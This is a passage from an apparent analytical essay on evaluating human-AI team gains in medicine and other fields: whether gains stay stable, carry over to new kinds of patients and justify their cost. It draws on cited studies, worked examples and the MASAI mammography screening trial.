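The hospital doesn't have to repeat the whole test after an update. It can run the new version on its stored scans in an afternoon, and the clinician's unaided answers to those scans are still valid if the clinician hasn't changed. It only has to collect the team's answers again, and at first only for the 60 scans that the new version reads differently. The hospital should mix these with other scans so that the clinician doesn't know which readings have changed. This shortcut assumes that the clinician treats the unchanged readings as before, which may stop being true once the clinician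 hears that the new version is better. A second test a few months later would show whether the clinician has learned the new version's weaknesses or has started to trust it too much.

### When the AI becomes much better than the person

Over several updates, the AI may become much more accurate than the clinician, which would shrink the gain from routing cases to the clinician. In the first fact-checking wave, the AI had low confidence in 15 percent of the sentences, and people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on those. If a later AI had low confidence in only 5 percent and people were 4 points more accurate on them, the routing formula gives a gain of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or about 4 sentences in 1,918. If people were not more accurate on any group of sentences, the best policy would be to route nothing to them.

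Even in the existing study, people couldn't beat the AI on the full set of sentences, with or without assistance, so the gain depended on finding the cases where they still did better. Jain and colleagues expect some such cases to remain, because AI systems can fail on particular problems in areas where they are generally excellent. They also argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about what people want. This may well be true of supervising an AI's values, but it gives no reason to expect a lasting gain in reading scans, where a biopsy determines the right answer.

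When a gain disappears, the process may have become less reliable, or the AI may have improved. We can't tell which from the gain alone. The first row of the table shows the result of the hospital's original test, and the other rows show possible results of a second test.

| | Clinician's errors | AI's errors | Team's errors | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 150 | 120 | 90 | 0.03 |
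| Better AI, and the clinician mostly follows it | 150 | 50 | 52 | −0.002 |
| Better AI, but the clinician often overrules it | 150 | 50 | 90 | −0.04 |
| Same AI, and the clinician now copies it | 150 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The gain is gone in all three cases, but patients are much safer than before in the second row, exactly as safe in the third, and worse off in the fourth. The third row is a reason to change the protocol, since the hospital is wasting most of what the new AI offers. Only the fourth row shows a loss of reliability. The clinician and the AI each make as many errors on their own as in the original test, so the loss comes from the change in the clinician's habits.

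If AI keeps improving, ordinary teams would get closer to the case of a perfect AI, which Ferrario and colleagues set aside as degenerate. The gain, which they call the central indicator, would then shrink even as the teams became more accurate. This doesn't contradict their account, since they deny that a gain is necessary for reliability. But evidence that the best teams are reliable will have to come from something other than a gain.

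Some of it can come from counting how often the clinician overrules the AI. A team that departs from the AI's answer on a given share of cases can't add more errors than that, so

L(team) ≤ L(AI) + share of cases where the clinician overrules the AI

In an earlier example, the AI made 10 errors in 1,000 scans and the clinician overruled it 14 times. The team could therefore have made at most 24 errors, a rate of 2.4 percent, which is well within a 5 percent standard. Its actual rate was 1.2 percent. A hospital can count overrulings on every live case without waiting for biopsies, though it still needs ground truth on a sample of recent scans to know the AI's own error rate. The method works best when the AI is accurate and rarely overruled, which is also when team gains are least informative. For the original team, which had a weaker AI and overruled it much more often, the limit would be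 too high to be useful.

A regulator might still care about the clinician's unaided skill, because the AI could fail or become unavailable. But the clinician working alone is a different process, and a hospital needs a separate test to find out how reliable that process is.

### What a record of stability needs

To show that a gain is stable, a hospital has to measure the clinician, the AI and the team on the same cases, and repeat the measurement over time. The record of each measurement should give the date, the software version, the protocol, and how long the people have worked with the AI. It should also list all three error rates alongside the gain, since the gain alone would not reveal Heydari's trap. Ferrario and colleagues' checklist already covers most of this, but a hospital could complete it only once, at deployment, and have nothing to compare the figures with.

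Clinicians may take less care over a first answer when they will get a second look, so occasional sessions with the AI switched off would better measure how well they perform alone. The Polish centers did something like this, because their trial used the date of each examination to decide whether the doctor would have the AI. A comparison group that never uses the AI would help separate the AI's effects from ordinary learning, which was difficult to do for the less experienced Norwegian doctors.

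Spreading the tests over several years doesn't require more scans. Five yearly tests of 200 scans each estimate the average gain about as well as one test of 1,000, and unlike the single test, they can reveal a large change. Small changes are much harder to detect. The hospital needed about 600 scans for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.03. For the same chance of detecting that the gain had fallen to 0.015, it would need about 4,800 scans in each of two tests. Most hospitals will be able to rule out a large drop but not a slow decline, and a finding of "no significant change" in a small test shouldn't count as evidence that the gain is stable.

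Good ground truth also becomes harder to get as the AI improves. Jain and colleagues expect this problem to grow because their correct answers come from human experts. Suppose an AI errs on 10 scans in 1,000, and the specialists who supply the correct answers err on 20 others. A hospital that scores the AI against those answers will count 30 errors. If the clinician makes the same 20 mistakes as the specialists and overrules the AI only on those scans, the team will appear to make 10 errors, for a gain of 0.02. In fact, the team makes 30 errors and the AI alone makes 10. The 20 wrong labels make a loss look like a gain, though they would have mattered much less with a weaker AI. Repeating the test every year with the same specialists would make the gain look stable.

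## Whether the gain carries over to new kinds of cases

A gain can disappear when the hospital starts to see different patients, even if the clinician and the AI haven't changed. Statisticians call this a distribution shift, a change in the kinds of cases or in how common each kind is. Ferrario and colleagues require a gain to be robust to "foreseeable distribution shifts" but don't specify which shifts those are.

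### A different mix of patients

Suppose the hospital's scans come from two groups. Patients in group A have symptoms, so the clinician knows where it hurts, which is information the AI lacks. People in group B are healthy and come for routine screening. The clinician, who is more used to sick patients, often overrules the AI when it correctly reports no tumor. The figures below are invented.

| | Clinician's error | AI's error | Team's error | Team gain, in points |
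|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (symptoms) | 16% | 12% | 6% | 6 |
| Group B (screening) | 15% | 10% | 14% | −4 |
| 80% group A, 20% group B | 15.8% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 4 |
| 30% group A, 70% group B | 15.3% | 10.6% | 11.6% | −1 |

The AI is the better member in both groups, so the overall gain is the average of the two gains, weighted by the size of each group. When 80 percent of scans come from group A, the gain is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 points. If the hospital opens a screening program and group A's share falls to 30 percent, the gain becomes 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1 point. The gain is negative whenever group A makes up less than 40 percent of the scans.

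Within each group, everyone performs as before. Working alone, the clinician and the AI would each make slightly fewer errors overall, because group B is a little easier for both. A vendor that monitored only the AI would report an improvement, even though the team no longer met a 10 percent standard.

A hospital that had recorded the gain for each group could have predicted this before it opened the program. But the prediction depends heavily on the group the hospital has tested least. In a test of 1,000 scans with the original mix, only 200 come from group B. Suppose the team fixes 6 of the AI's errors in group B and adds 14 new ones, while in group A it fixes 64 and adds 16. The overall gain is 4 points, give or take about 2. The predicted gain for the new mix is −1, give or take about 3, so the hospital can't tell whether to expect a gain or a loss. Testing 500 scans from each group would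 reduce that uncertainty to about 2 points.

### Gains that exist only on average

In this example, the team has a real gain in one of the groups. But a team can have an overall gain without a gain on any single kind of case, as Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) showed in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. In their illustration, a doctor and an AI grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 for two equally common kinds of patient record. The loss is the average number of grades by which an answer is off.

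| | Doctor's loss | AI's loss | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of record | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second kind of record | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team does worse than the AI on the first kind of case and worse than the doctor on the second. It beats both on average because each member is bad at one kind, and the team gives more weight to whichever member is better at each kind.

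In their model, the team's loss on each kind of case is a weighted average of its members' losses. When the AI is the better member overall, their condition for a gain can be rearranged as

team gain = Σ *pᵢwᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *hᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of cases of kind *i*, *wᵢ* is the weight the team gives the human on them, and *aᵢ* and *hᵢ* are the AI's and the human's losses. For the records in the table, this is 0.5 × 0.25 × (0.20 − 1.15) + 0.5 × 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.05. Listening to the doctor costs the team something on the first kind of record and gains it more on the second.

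A new mix changes only the share of each kind of record. Here, the team has a gain as long as the first kind makes up between about 14 and 59 percent of the records. Outside that range the gain disappears, but the team's answers stay about as good, with a loss between 0.44 and 0.46 whatever the mix. In the screening example, by contrast, the team's answers got much worse. A hospital that looked only at the gain couldn't tell these two situations apart.

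Donahue and colleagues also proved that a team can't gain if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. Group A must therefore contain some kind of patient for whom the clinician beats the AI, perhaps those who can point to the painful spot. If such patients became rarer, the 6-point gain would shrink, and a hospital that tracked only groups A and B wouldn't see why.

They also show that a team with a gain must do no better than the unaided human on at least one kind of case. On the second kind of record, the doctor is off by 0.35 grades alone and by 0.46 with the AI. If those records came mostly from one ethnic group, grading would become less accurate for that group while it improved for everyone else. Both results assume that the team never beats both members on any single kind of case, which real teams sometimes do.

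### When nobody knows how good the AI is

For an entirely new kind of case, the hospital has no error rates to reweight. It can immediately see how often the clinician and the AI agree, but it has to wait for biopsies to learn which was right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder asked when a person in this position can safely use an AI's forecast.

Their basic model has an unknown quantity θ, such as a patient's future blood pressure, and two signals, the human's forecast *H* and the AI's forecast *A*. Each signal is some multiple of θ plus a normally distributed error, and everything is measured as a difference from its average. The person knows how accurate *H* is and how closely *H* and *A* move together. They don't know the covariance of *A* and θ (a measure of how strongly the two move together), except that it is at least some positive number δ.

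*H* is already the best forecast the person can make without the AI. The person now adds a multiple *b* of the AI's forecast, giving *H* + *bA*. This changes the average squared error by

*b*²Var(*A*) − 2*b*Cov(θ − *H*, *A*)

The first part is the cost of adding another noisy number. The second is the benefit, which exists if *A* tends to be high when the person has guessed too low. For a small enough *b* the benefit outweighs the cost, provided that Cov(θ − *H*, *A*) is positive. Byun and Wilder show that

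Cov(θ − *H*, *A*) = *s* × Cov(θ, *A*) − (covariance of the two errors)

where *s* is the share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is error. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the right-hand side is at least *s*δ, which is positive. The person can then choose a *b* that improves on *H* however good the AI turns out to be, as long as it meets the minimum.

If the errors are positively correlated, let γ be the largest covariance they could have. Adding a positive multiple of *A* is then guaranteed to help if and only if

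γ < *s*δ

and the largest reduction in squared error that anyone can guarantee is (*s*δ − γ)²/Var(*A*).

Suppose the human's squared error is 50, *s* is 0.5, δ is 40 and Var(*A*) is 100. If the errors are uncorrelated, the person can guarantee a reduction of 4, to 46. If the covariance of the errors could be as high as 10, the guaranteed reduction is only 1. If it could be as high as 20, an error correlation of about 0.44, no reduction is guaranteed.

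When two forecasts agree, they may both be right or they may share a mistake, and the person can't tell which without knowing the truth. The condition in effect requires the AI's forecast to move more closely with the truth than with the human's own forecast. Somebody who knew exactly how good the AI was could use any information in *A* that *H* lacked to make some improvement, even if the errors were positively correlated. This is a strong argument for getting at least some correct answers for new cases before relying on the AI.

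Byun and Wilder compare the combination only with the human, not with the AI, so their result guarantees augmentation but not a team gain. An excellent AI might well beat a combination that gave it so little weight. They also assume that the human's accuracy is known, which may not be true of a clinician who has also never seen such cases. They expect guarantees to be even harder to get without this assumption.

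### Shared errors in real forecasts

Byun and Wilder then checked how human and model errors are related in practice. They had GPT-5 answer 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, and GPT-5-mini predict effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. They also tried prompts designed to make the models' errors less like people's. The most effective was a contrarian prompt, in which they told the model to give an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

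| | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, ordinary prompt | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Error correlation, contrarian prompt | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Model's squared error, ordinary prompt | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| Model's squared error, contrarian prompt | 0.216 | 0.0351 |
| Human's squared error, after calibration | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Combination, ordinary prompt | 0.154 | 0.00510 |
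| Combination, contrarian prompt | 0.153 | 0.00490 |

Human and model errors were positively correlated on both sets. Several prompts weakened the correlation, but it became negative in only one of 12 pairings of prompt and task, the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments. There, the prompt made the model's own forecasts worse but the combined human-model forecasts slightly better. The combined forecasts' error was about 6 percent below the human's, compared with 3 percent under the ordinary prompt.

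The ForecastBench correlation is hard to interpret. Before calibration, the human forecasts had a squared error of 0.514, but someone who answered "50 percent" to every question would have an error of at most 0.25. Telling the model to go against typical forecasters also halved its error. Something seems to have pushed both sets of forecasts in the wrong direction, and that alone could produce a correlation close to 1. The survey experiments are probably the better guide to how similar human and model errors are.

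In another test, which bears more directly on distribution shift, Byun and Wilder worked out the best weights for combining human and model forecasts on every topic but one, then applied those weights to the topic they had left out. For comparison, they worked out weights from part of the left-out topic and tested both sets of weights on the rest of that topic.

| Left-out topic | Squared error × 1,000, weights from other topics | Squared error × 1,000, weights from the same topic |
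|---|---|---|
| Immigration attitudes (survey) | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| Race and ethnicity (survey) | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims (survey) | 20.46 | 13.28 |
| Framing (survey) | 12.26 | 12.01 |
| Gender norms (survey) | 14.03 | 14.40 |
| Closing prices (ForecastBench) | 178 | 343 |

The borrowed weights did worse on 9 of the 14 topics and better on the other 5. On immigration and on race, their error was more than six times as large. These figures are rough, since the 43 survey experiments were spread over ten topics. The borrowed weights may have done better on prices because they came from more data. The test doesn't show whether a gain carried over, because it compares two combinations with each other and not with the human or the model alone.

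Byun and Wilder tracked a statistic based on how the human's and the AI's answers relate to each other, and found that it wasn't a dependable warning that a gain was in danger. It changed most on the price questions, where the borrowed weights did better. A dependable version would be convenient for a hospital, because computing it requires no biopsies.

### Teams tested on unfamiliar cases

Experiments with actual teams are more relevant than combinations calculated afterwards. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran an early one, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, because they suspected the usual tests favored the AI. Researchers typically split a dataset at random, train the AI on one part and test it on the other, so the AI never sees an unfamiliar kind of case. People might contribute more when the patterns the AI learned no longer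 hold.

For two tasks, they trained simple AIs on defendants aged about 25 or over and tested them on younger defendants as well. One task was to predict who would violate the terms of pretrial release, and the other was to predict who would reoffend within two years. For a third task, they trained an AI to identify people's professions from longer biographies and tested it on shorter ones as well. For each task, 1,296 online workers each judged ten cases of the kind the AI was trained on and ten of the new kind, with different kinds of help or none.

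| Task | Unaided people, familiar | AI, familiar | Unaided people, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did significantly worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they came closer to the AI's performance, and some groups in the pretrial task did slightly better, but no group beat the AI significantly. Letting people change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed didn't improve accuracy.

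The gap narrowed mainly because the AI did worse on unfamiliar cases. In the two defendant tasks, where random guessing would be right half the time, people and the AI were each right only about 55 percent of the time on those cases. With a small gain, a team would still have been wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Today's models are far more capable, and the workers weren't judges, so we can't infer much about current teams from these percentages. The design is still good because it tests the same people and the same AI on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

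New cases can also take the people on the team beyond what they know. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who chatted with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, those who chatted for more than one turn were less likely to be right. This suggests that many people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy produces a gain only if people know some answers that the model gets wrong.

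Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered these questions correctly 75 percent of the time. They found no overall advantage for the ways of working they tested, although seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. They expect the advantage from human knowledge to shrink as models improve.

Even when the questions are within people's abilities, a gain may depend on how often the AI is right. Riedl and Weidmann found that on questions the AI got right in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, its advice raised people's accuracy by 6 to 25 points, depending on the task. The advice made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, so if it is wrong more often on new cases, people could do worse with its advice than without it.

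Medical studies often include an external dataset of cases from outside the data used to develop the AI. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports that, on external data, senior clinicians were right 96.8 percent of the time alone and 98.1 percent of the time when a formula averaged their confidence with the AI's. The AI alone was right 97 percent of the time on average across datasets. If it did better than that on the external data, the team's gain over the more accurate of the two could be smaller or absent. Because a formula combined the answers, the result doesn't show how clinicians would use the AI's advice on unfamiliar scans.

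### Which shifts to plan for

Ferrario and colleagues count stress tests for foreseeable shifts as one sign that a team meets the standards of its field. A stress test measures performance under conditions chosen because they might cause the team to fail. A stress test of a gain measures the clinician alone, the AI alone and the team on the same unfamiliar cases.

A shift can reasonably be called foreseeable if people who know the work could name it before it happened. A hospital planning a screening program knows that its mix of patients will change. It also knows when it is about to buy a new scanner or take over a clinic in another town, and it can collect a sample of scans first. Nobody can collect scans of a disease that doesn't exist yet, so for shifts of that kind the hospital has to rely on monitoring and on rules for when the clinician should ignore the AI.

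The list should also depend on what someone wants to claim. A hospital that uses the AI only on its own patients can list only the changes it expects there. A vendor that sells the product nationally should include every kind of scanner and patient its customers have. Vendors have a reason to list only the changes their product can handle, so it would be better for a regulator or a hospital to draw up the list.

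A gain that persists in such a test is stronger evidence than an equal gain on familiar cases because it rules out more explanations. Suppose two explanations for the hospital's original gain are equally likely. The clinician may recognize the AI's mistakes from the scans themselves, or the gain may depend on some peculiarity of the hospital's data, such as which scanner it uses for its sickest patients. Under either explanation, another batch of familiar scans would show a gain about 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a second gain on such scans would not help decide between them.

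Suppose the chance of a gain on scans from a different hospital is 70 percent under the first explanation and 20 percent under the second. The ratio is now 3.5, so a gain raises the probability of the first explanation from 50 to 78 percent. If there is no gain, the probability falls to 27 percent.

The team may show a gain on one of several shifts by luck, so the hospital should choose the shifts in advance and report every result, as it should when it compares many protocols.

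The hospital should also set a limit on the team's error rate under each shift. Suppose that on scans from the other hospital, the clinician errs on 25 percent, the AI on 30 percent and the team on 20 percent. The team's error rate has risen from 7.6 percent to 20 percent, yet the gain still passes the stress test because it is 5 points, up from 4 with the hospital's original mix of patients.

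## Whether the gain is worth its cost

A gain can last for years and hold up on new kinds of patients but still take more of a clinician's time than it is worth. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also require gains to be efficient, and they offer a formula for checking this.

### Subtracting cost from gain

The formula is

net gain = team gain − λ × cost

The cost is the effort the team puts in, such as minutes of review, second opinions, audits and paperwork. Error and effort are measured in different units, so the formula needs a conversion rate, λ (lambda), which is the smallest reduction in error that an institution requires for one unit of effort. Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity efficient when the net gain is positive.

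Suppose the hospital sets λ at 0.01 per minute, meaning that it wants to avoid at least one error for every 100 minutes of clinicians' time. The team gain is 0.03, and the team needs two minutes of a clinician's time per scan that the AI alone would not. The net gain is

0.03 − 0.01 × 2 = +0.01

If the team needed four minutes, the net gain would be 0.03 − 0.01 × 4 = −0.01. The hospital would then avoid one error for every 133 minutes of work, compared with one for every 67 minutes when the team needs two.

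The gain and the cost must both be per case or both be totals. Ferrario and colleagues add up the cost over all cases, but some of the losses they mention, such as mean squared error, are averages. A hospital that subtracted the total cost from the average gain would get a meaningless 0.03 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −19.97. With totals for both, the team avoids 30 errors and uses 2,000 minutes, so the net gain is 30 − 20 = 10 errors, or 0.01 per scan as before.

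The gain and the cost must also be measured against the same benchmark, which Ferrario and colleagues don't specify. The clinician already spent a minute and a half on each scan, so a vendor might count only the half minute the AI added. That extra time is measured against the clinician alone, so it should be compared with the team's improvement on the clinician, which is 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06.

| Compared with | Reduction in error | Extra minutes per scan | Net gain |
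|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0.03 | 2 | 0.01 |
| The clinician alone | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.055 |

Subtracting the half minute from the gain over the AI would make the team look more efficient than it is. If the law requires a clinician to read every scan anyway, the second row is the relevant one, but it measures augmentation.

### Three ways to set λ

An institution can take λ from a rule it already has. If a hospital adds a minute of expert review only when that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point, its λ is 0.01 per minute.

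A hospital can also borrow from health economics, which uses thresholds for how much a health system should pay for an extra year of healthy life. The hospital could convert such a threshold into missed tumors avoided per staff hour. With invented figures, if a clinician's time costs $3 a minute and avoiding an error is worth $300, λ is 3/300 = 0.01 errors avoided per minute.

The third method is consultation, in which experts, the people affected and oversight bodies discuss what the trade-off should be. The institution records their reasons so that others can audit them. Ferrario and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes uses where the consent of those involved matters. It is slower than the other methods, but it is the only one that necessarily gives patients a say.

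In high-risk institutions such as hospitals, scarce staff make each minute more valuable, which raises λ, but high stakes make each avoided error more valuable, which lowers it. If avoiding an error were worth $3,000 instead of $300, λ would be 0.001, and even the four-minute team would have a net gain of 0.026. Ferrario and colleagues expect λ to be higher in these institutions, where they say interaction is expensive, but this leaves out the value of avoiding errors. They are right that nobody can interpret a claim of efficiency without knowing λ. Their checklist asks institutions to report its value, how they chose it and how often they review it.

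### Why an expensive gain might be weaker evidence

An exhausting protocol can produce correct answers as often as an easy one, so the extra effort doesn't by itself make a team's answers less credible. If a staff shortage led the hospital to raise λ from 0.01 to 0.02, the two-minute team's net gain would fall from +0.01 to −0.01. The clinician, the AI and the patients wouldn't have changed, so the team's answers could hardly have become less credible. Ferrario and colleagues accept that two institutions may legitimately choose different values of λ for the same task, and the strength of the evidence can't depend on that choice.

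This favors a practical reading of the efficiency condition, in which cost determines whether a hospital should use the team but is irrelevant to whether a patient should believe it.

There is also an evidential reading, on which a burdensome gain is less likely to last because people take shortcuts. Suppose the clinician follows the four-minute protocol throughout the test, but on a fraction *q* of ordinary scans is too busy and signs whatever the AI reports. The gain on ordinary scans is then

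0.03 × (1 − *q*)

so skipping the protocol half the time halves the gain. If the busy clinician instead glances at the scan, ignores the AI and errs 15 percent of the time, the gain is 0.03 − 0.06*q*, and it disappears when *q* reaches a half.

On this reading, the time and effort a protocol takes matter because they help predict whether people will follow it. A hospital can often check whether they do directly by recording how long clinicians spend on each scan and whether they enter a first answer before opening the AI's. If the gain was measured over two years of ordinary work, the error rates already include the effects of any shortcuts people took. The efficiency condition then adds little to the requirement that gains be stable. It adds more when the test gave people time they don't normally have, or when the hospital is about to increase their workload.

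Ferrario and colleagues give nearly all practical reasons. They warn that longer deliberation and constant monitoring may "erode the practical value of the gain." For the forensic examiner Clarice, the costs they list are delayed investigations and court backlogs, which don't make her reports less accurate. Yet they conclude that small gains achieved at high cost "may carry little justificatory weight," which is a claim about evidence. They count what it takes to sustain a gain, as well as to obtain it, among the costs, but they never argue that burdened people will take shortcuts. Their text therefore supports the practical reading, even though their conclusion about evidence needs the evidential one.

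### Making people think harder

Experiments can partly show whether extra effort improves a team's answers. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied "cognitive forcing functions," features that make people think before they accept an answer. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people immediately saw its suggestion with a simple explanation, and sometimes with its confidence. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer. The hospital's "answer, look,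 answer again" protocol uses this last design.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

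Forced deliberation helped people when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. Overall, forced deliberation made no significant difference, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. People with either kind of help did better than people without help (augmentation), but they identified the right ingredient less often than the AI alone, so there was no complementarity.

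If forced deliberation helps when the AI is wrong but not overall, it probably does some harm when the AI is right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the correct ingredient about 72 percent of the time with simple explanations and 67 percent with forced deliberation. If those rough figures held elsewhere, forced deliberation would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong on fewer than about a fifth of cases, and many current systems are wrong less often than that.

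The effort was modest. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones but no more difficult to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) still describes balancing friction as a central challenge for designers, since too little fails to make people think and too much can reduce their performance. This last risk gives some support to the evidential reading, because it means a burden can make answers worse as well as slower.

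### Studies that measured both time and accuracy

In the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues found that every form of AI assistance made raters slower. Raters took longest when they saw only the search results, and adding the selected quotations also slowed them considerably. Showing raters the search results and quotations improved accuracy in the second wave but not significantly in the third. If this display still took as long to read in the third wave, it had become inefficient without any change in λ.

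Routing can limit the time spent on such checks. In the first wave, people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on the 15 percent of sentences sent to them. At a λ of 0.01 per minute, it would be worth spending up to nearly 11 minutes checking each routed sentence, counting the time of everyone who voted on it. That averages about 1.6 minutes per sentence across all sentences.

AI assistance sometimes both saves time and improves accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a program that helps people check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant fails to respond. In 204 paired comparisons, people with the program were 6.0 percent more accurate and spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement. These figures show augmentation, since they compare people with and without the AI.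 Because the program saved time, the cost in the formula would be negative, and the net gain over the unaided person would be positive for any λ.

Saving time is not always a good sign, however. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for information in videos. When the AI gave deceptive answers, people with long videos still finished 24.1 percent faster than people without AI, a smaller saving than with a helpful AI. With short videos, they were 1.5 percent slower. The researchers suggest that some people became suspicious and spent time checking. If so, some of the time an efficient protocol saves is time people would have spent catching the AI's mistakes. A protocol may take little time because it is well designed or because nobody is checking, and we can't tell which from the time alone.

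### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from ordinary practice on how much specialist time human-AI teams need comes from the MASAI breast cancer screening trial in Sweden. European programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). This finds more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of radiologists' time, and radiologists are in short supply. The trial tested whether AI could safely reduce that work.

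Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites took part. After each examination, a computer randomly assigned it to one of two workflows. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests, but had instructions to recall the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

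Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published the first results in 2023, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, after 80,033 women had enrolled. The AI workflow required 46,345 readings, 44.3 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Detection did not collapse when most women had only one reader, which is what this analysis was meant to check.

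*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the full trial and found a significant difference in detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

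| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

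The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range is from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the AI workflow met their standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 percent, but the trial did not establish a reduction.

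The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because the two groups had different numbers of known cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which brings the totals to 420 and 355. Randomly assigned groups of equal size should have had about the same number. Some of the difference may be luck, but the AI workflow probably also found cancers of a kind that went undetected in the control group because they had not yet caused symptoms or never would. Finding cancers that would never cause symptoms leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones and the AI group had no more low-grade growths of the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless, than the control group.

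A hospital choosing between these workflows hardly needs λ, the conversion rate between accuracy and effort, because the more accurate workflow also used fewer readings. The researchers didn't measure reading time, but an AI-supported reading would have to take about 80 percent longer than an ordinary one for the two workflows to take the same total time. Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 readings an hour, the reduction in the first analysis alone saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. The price of the software and the cost of later treatment still matter, and Hernström and colleagues wrote that economic analyses were under way.

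The radiologists also worked under real conditions, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. If the AI workflow led them to take shortcuts, the results already include the effect. On the evidential reading, this makes the trial better evidence of how the workflow will perform than a laboratory test would be.

### What MASAI leaves untested

The trial supports a change of workflow but, as Heydari points out, it doesn't test complementarity. Testing that would require comparable results for one radiologist alone and for the AI alone. Two radiologists read the control group's mammograms, and nobody ran the AI on them. In the other group, the radiologists knew the AI's score before they began, so there were no unaided readings.

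The result for the AI alone is missing, and the AI's scores may not be enough to supply it. The table uses figures from the 2023 analysis and supposes that the AI had recalled every woman above a certain score.

| | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, recalling the riskiest 1% | 136 | 354 |
| AI alone, recalling every score of 10 | 208 | 2,667 |
| Radiologists with AI | 244 | 617 |

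Radiologists with AI appear to have found more cancers than the AI alone at the second threshold, with far fewer false alarms, but this comparison is partly circular because the radiologists decided whom to recall. If the AI gave a woman with cancer a high score and they cleared her, this table counts her as a false alarm by the AI. The hospital that ordered biopsies only when its team saw a tumor had a similar problem. The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the riskiest group, and the 2023 analysis couldn't show how many of the other 301 had cancer.

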